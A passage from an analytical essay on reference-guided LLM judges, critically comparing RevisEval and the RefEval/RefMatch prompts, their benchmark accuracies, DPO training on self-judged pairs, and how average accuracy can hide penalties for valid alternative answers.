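If the reviser misses an error in a response, the reference contains the same error, and the judge may treat the match as evidence that the response is right. Zheng and colleagues had avoided the risk of copied mistakes by generating the reference in a separate call, but RevisEval brings it back because the reviser has the responses in its prompt.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a missed error does little damage. Suppose the first response consists of an error, E₁, and two good parts, H₂ and H₃, while the second consists of H₂, H₃ and another good part, H₄. A successful revision contains H₂, H₃ and H₄, so the judge prefers the second response. If the reviser misses the error, the revision contains E₁, H₂, H₃ and H₄, which is equally close to both responses, and the judge does no worse than it would without a reference.

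This argument assumes that the reviser adds H₄ even though it misses E₁. A reviser that rates the first response as good enough can return it unchanged, which gives the judge a reference identical to the worse response. In the "Emotions" example, the revision was instead identical to the better response. In such cases, the reviser has largely decided the comparison before the judge reads anything. Even BLEU, a word-overlap metric, reached an average accuracy of 60.0% when it compared responses with Llama's revisions, about the same as the 59.9% that Llama reached as a judge without a reference.

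GPT-4o rated the correctness of the LLMBar revisions at 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.2 for the original responses. This suggests that the reviser, a GPT-4 model, fixes many errors, although GPT-4o may overlook the errors that the reviser missed.

Harder questions are a better test because the reviser often cannot solve them. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between a correct and an incorrect response to questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and Omni-MATH (olympiad-level math).

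| Reference for GPT-4o | GPQA | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 60.9% |
| Its own answer | 60.3% | 58.0% |
| Its own revision | 70.9% | 61.4% |

The drop when the judge used its own answer as the reference fits Lin and colleagues' finding that self-generated references are only as reliable as the judge's knowledge. The revision avoided this drop but added very little. On JudgeBench, another set of difficult pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's overall accuracy rose from 52.6% to 63.7%, but its accuracy on the math questions fell from 69.6% to 64.3%.

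For single-answer grading, revision should reduce false rejections because the reference keeps the response's approach. But it may increase false acceptances when the reviser misses an error. The study reports only accuracy and correlations with human scores, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### A guide to quality or a text to match

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the reference fixed and wrote two prompts for using it. With RefEval, the judge chooses the response that better follows the instruction, using the reference as an example of a successful response and as a source for checking facts. With RefMatch, the judge chooses the response more similar to the reference.

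In an invented example, the instruction is "Suggest a way to relax after work" and the reference is "Take a walk in the park." One response is "Have a warm bath" and the other is "Take a walk along the motorway." A judge with the RefEval prompt could choose the bath as the better suggestion, while one with the RefMatch prompt might choose the walk.

The two prompts overlap more than their names suggest. Like RefMatch, RefEval has the judge compare how closely each response matches the reference, and it discourages content that the reference lacks. RefMatch has the judge ignore similar wording or formatting if a response fails to follow the instruction.

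Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 1,385 pairs from five sets, including LLMBar, MT-Bench and summaries written to specific instructions. GPT-4o wrote the references. The judges were GPT-4o itself and 11 weaker models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders. The table gives average accuracy across the sets.

| Prompt | 11 weaker judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
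| No reference, Shi and colleagues' prompt | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| No reference, earlier LLMBar prompt | 72.3% | 86.9% |
| The judge's own answer, LLMBar prompt | 73.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer, LLMBar prompt | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer, earlier HREF prompt | 74.8% | 84.8% |
| RefMatch | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| RefEval | 79.1% | 87.6% |

Adding GPT-4o's answer to the LLMBar prompt gained the weaker judges only 1.7 points. RefEval gained 5.4 points over Shi and colleagues' own reference-free prompt, which is otherwise worded nearly the same. The instructions for using a reference therefore seem to matter about as much as having one. The paper's headline gain of 6.8 points is RefEval's lead over the older LLMBar prompt, so it includes some benefit from better general instructions.

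The gains were largest for judges that did badly on their own. Mistral Nemo rose from 63.7% to 73.2% and Llama 3.1 8B from 71.8% to 79.4%. Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as significant for every model. On the MT-Bench pairs, the two largest of these judges averaged 79.5% with RefEval and 81.1% without a reference, a difference of about three pairs in 200.

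With RefMatch, which rewards resemblance to the reference, the weaker judges scored 1.4 points lower than with RefEval but 4 points higher than with no reference. GPT-4o scored 3 points lower with RefMatch than with RefEval and 2.2 points lower than with no reference. Looking for the response most like a good one can therefore help a weak judge, but it makes a strong judge less accurate when it replaces the judge's own assessment. Because the prompts overlap, these results probably understate how much rewarding resemblance lowers accuracy.

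References also helped when judges scored one response at a time from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues treated the response with the higher score as the winner, and references raised the weaker judges' average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. This accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, so it doesn't show whether good but unusual responses received fair scores. Two such responses could both score too low and still be in the right order.

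### Who writes the reference

Better models wrote more useful references, but even those helped a strong judge only a little. The table gives RefEval's accuracy on four of the five sets.

| Writer of the reference | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
| No reference | 83.2% | 71.0% |

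Tulu's references barely improved the Llama judge's results. Shi and colleagues report a gain of about 3 points in their text, but they use a baseline of 80.3%, which matches Llama's result on a single set.

They also had an expert, who did not see the responses, rewrite 23 of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial part of LLMBar. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. This is weak evidence for human editing because GPT-4o had judged all 23 cases wrongly, so changing those references could only raise its score or leave it the same. Elsewhere, the paper reports 88.9% for GPT-4o on the same pairs with unedited references. The three other judges tested each improved by about 2 points with the edited references.

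Several references could in principle cover more of the acceptable responses. When judges compared each pair once per reference and took a majority vote, average accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. The gain may be small because leading models write similar answers, or because judging few pairs correctly depended on an acceptable answer that the first reference did not cover.

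### Training on the verdicts

Shi and colleagues then used the verdicts to train two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions for about $40. Each model first learned to imitate these references. It then wrote five responses to each instruction and judged all ten pairs itself to find the best and worst responses.

Training on these two responses used direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

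loss = −log σ(β [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred response and l is the rejected one. p is the probability the model now gives a response, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write w and less likely to write l.

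The table compares ways of choosing the best and worst responses. The scores come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language-model judge compares a model's responses with GPT-4's. ArmoRM is a separate model trained to predict preferences.

| How the pairs were chosen | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
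| ROUGE (shared words) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| The model itself, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model itself, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

RefEval added between 2.3 and 5.6 points over judging without a reference. Both versions had already learned from the same references in the first stage, so this difference comes from using the references in the verdicts. ROUGE and BERTScore, which reward only similarity to the reference, did worse than the judge without a reference in all four columns. They are a cleaner test of resemblance than RefMatch. A judge following the RefMatch prompt might have done better than these simple measures, but Shi and colleagues did not train a model on RefMatch verdicts.

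References helped both models substantially on coding and math questions. On creative tasks, they helped Llama considerably but Qwen less. References from the weaker GPT-4o-mini still improved Llama's results, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard, which has more coding and math.

Language models rather than people gave all these final scores, so part of the gain could reflect a style that model judges score highly. The scores also do not measure variety. If the judge ranks an unusual but good response last of the five, training makes the model less likely to write that way, and its average score could still rise.

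### What the averages leave out

As with strong proofs, a judge's average results can improve while it gets worse at recognizing valid alternatives. The following invented example uses accuracies close to those of the weaker judges.

| | Pairs | Right without a reference | Right with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response resembles the reference | 900 | 660 | 770 |
| Better response takes another approach | 100 | 80 | 20 |
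| All pairs | 1,000 | 740 | 790 |

Accuracy rises from 74% to 79%, although the judge now picks the worse response in 80 of the 100 pairs where the better one takes another approach. Agreement between different judges could also rise, since judges given the same reference may make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that agreement rose from 76.6% to 81.4% with RefEval.

The choice of test pairs also hides the problem. Both studies dropped ties from some of their sets, and Shi and colleagues excluded brainstorming and open questions, partly because the labels were too subjective. For the summaries, they kept only pairs on which every annotator agreed. These choices make the labels more reliable but remove many of the cases where two different responses are equally good.

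The discarded ties could more directly test whether a judge rewards resemblance to the reference. It does if its preference between two equally good responses switches when the reference changes from one response's approach to the other's.
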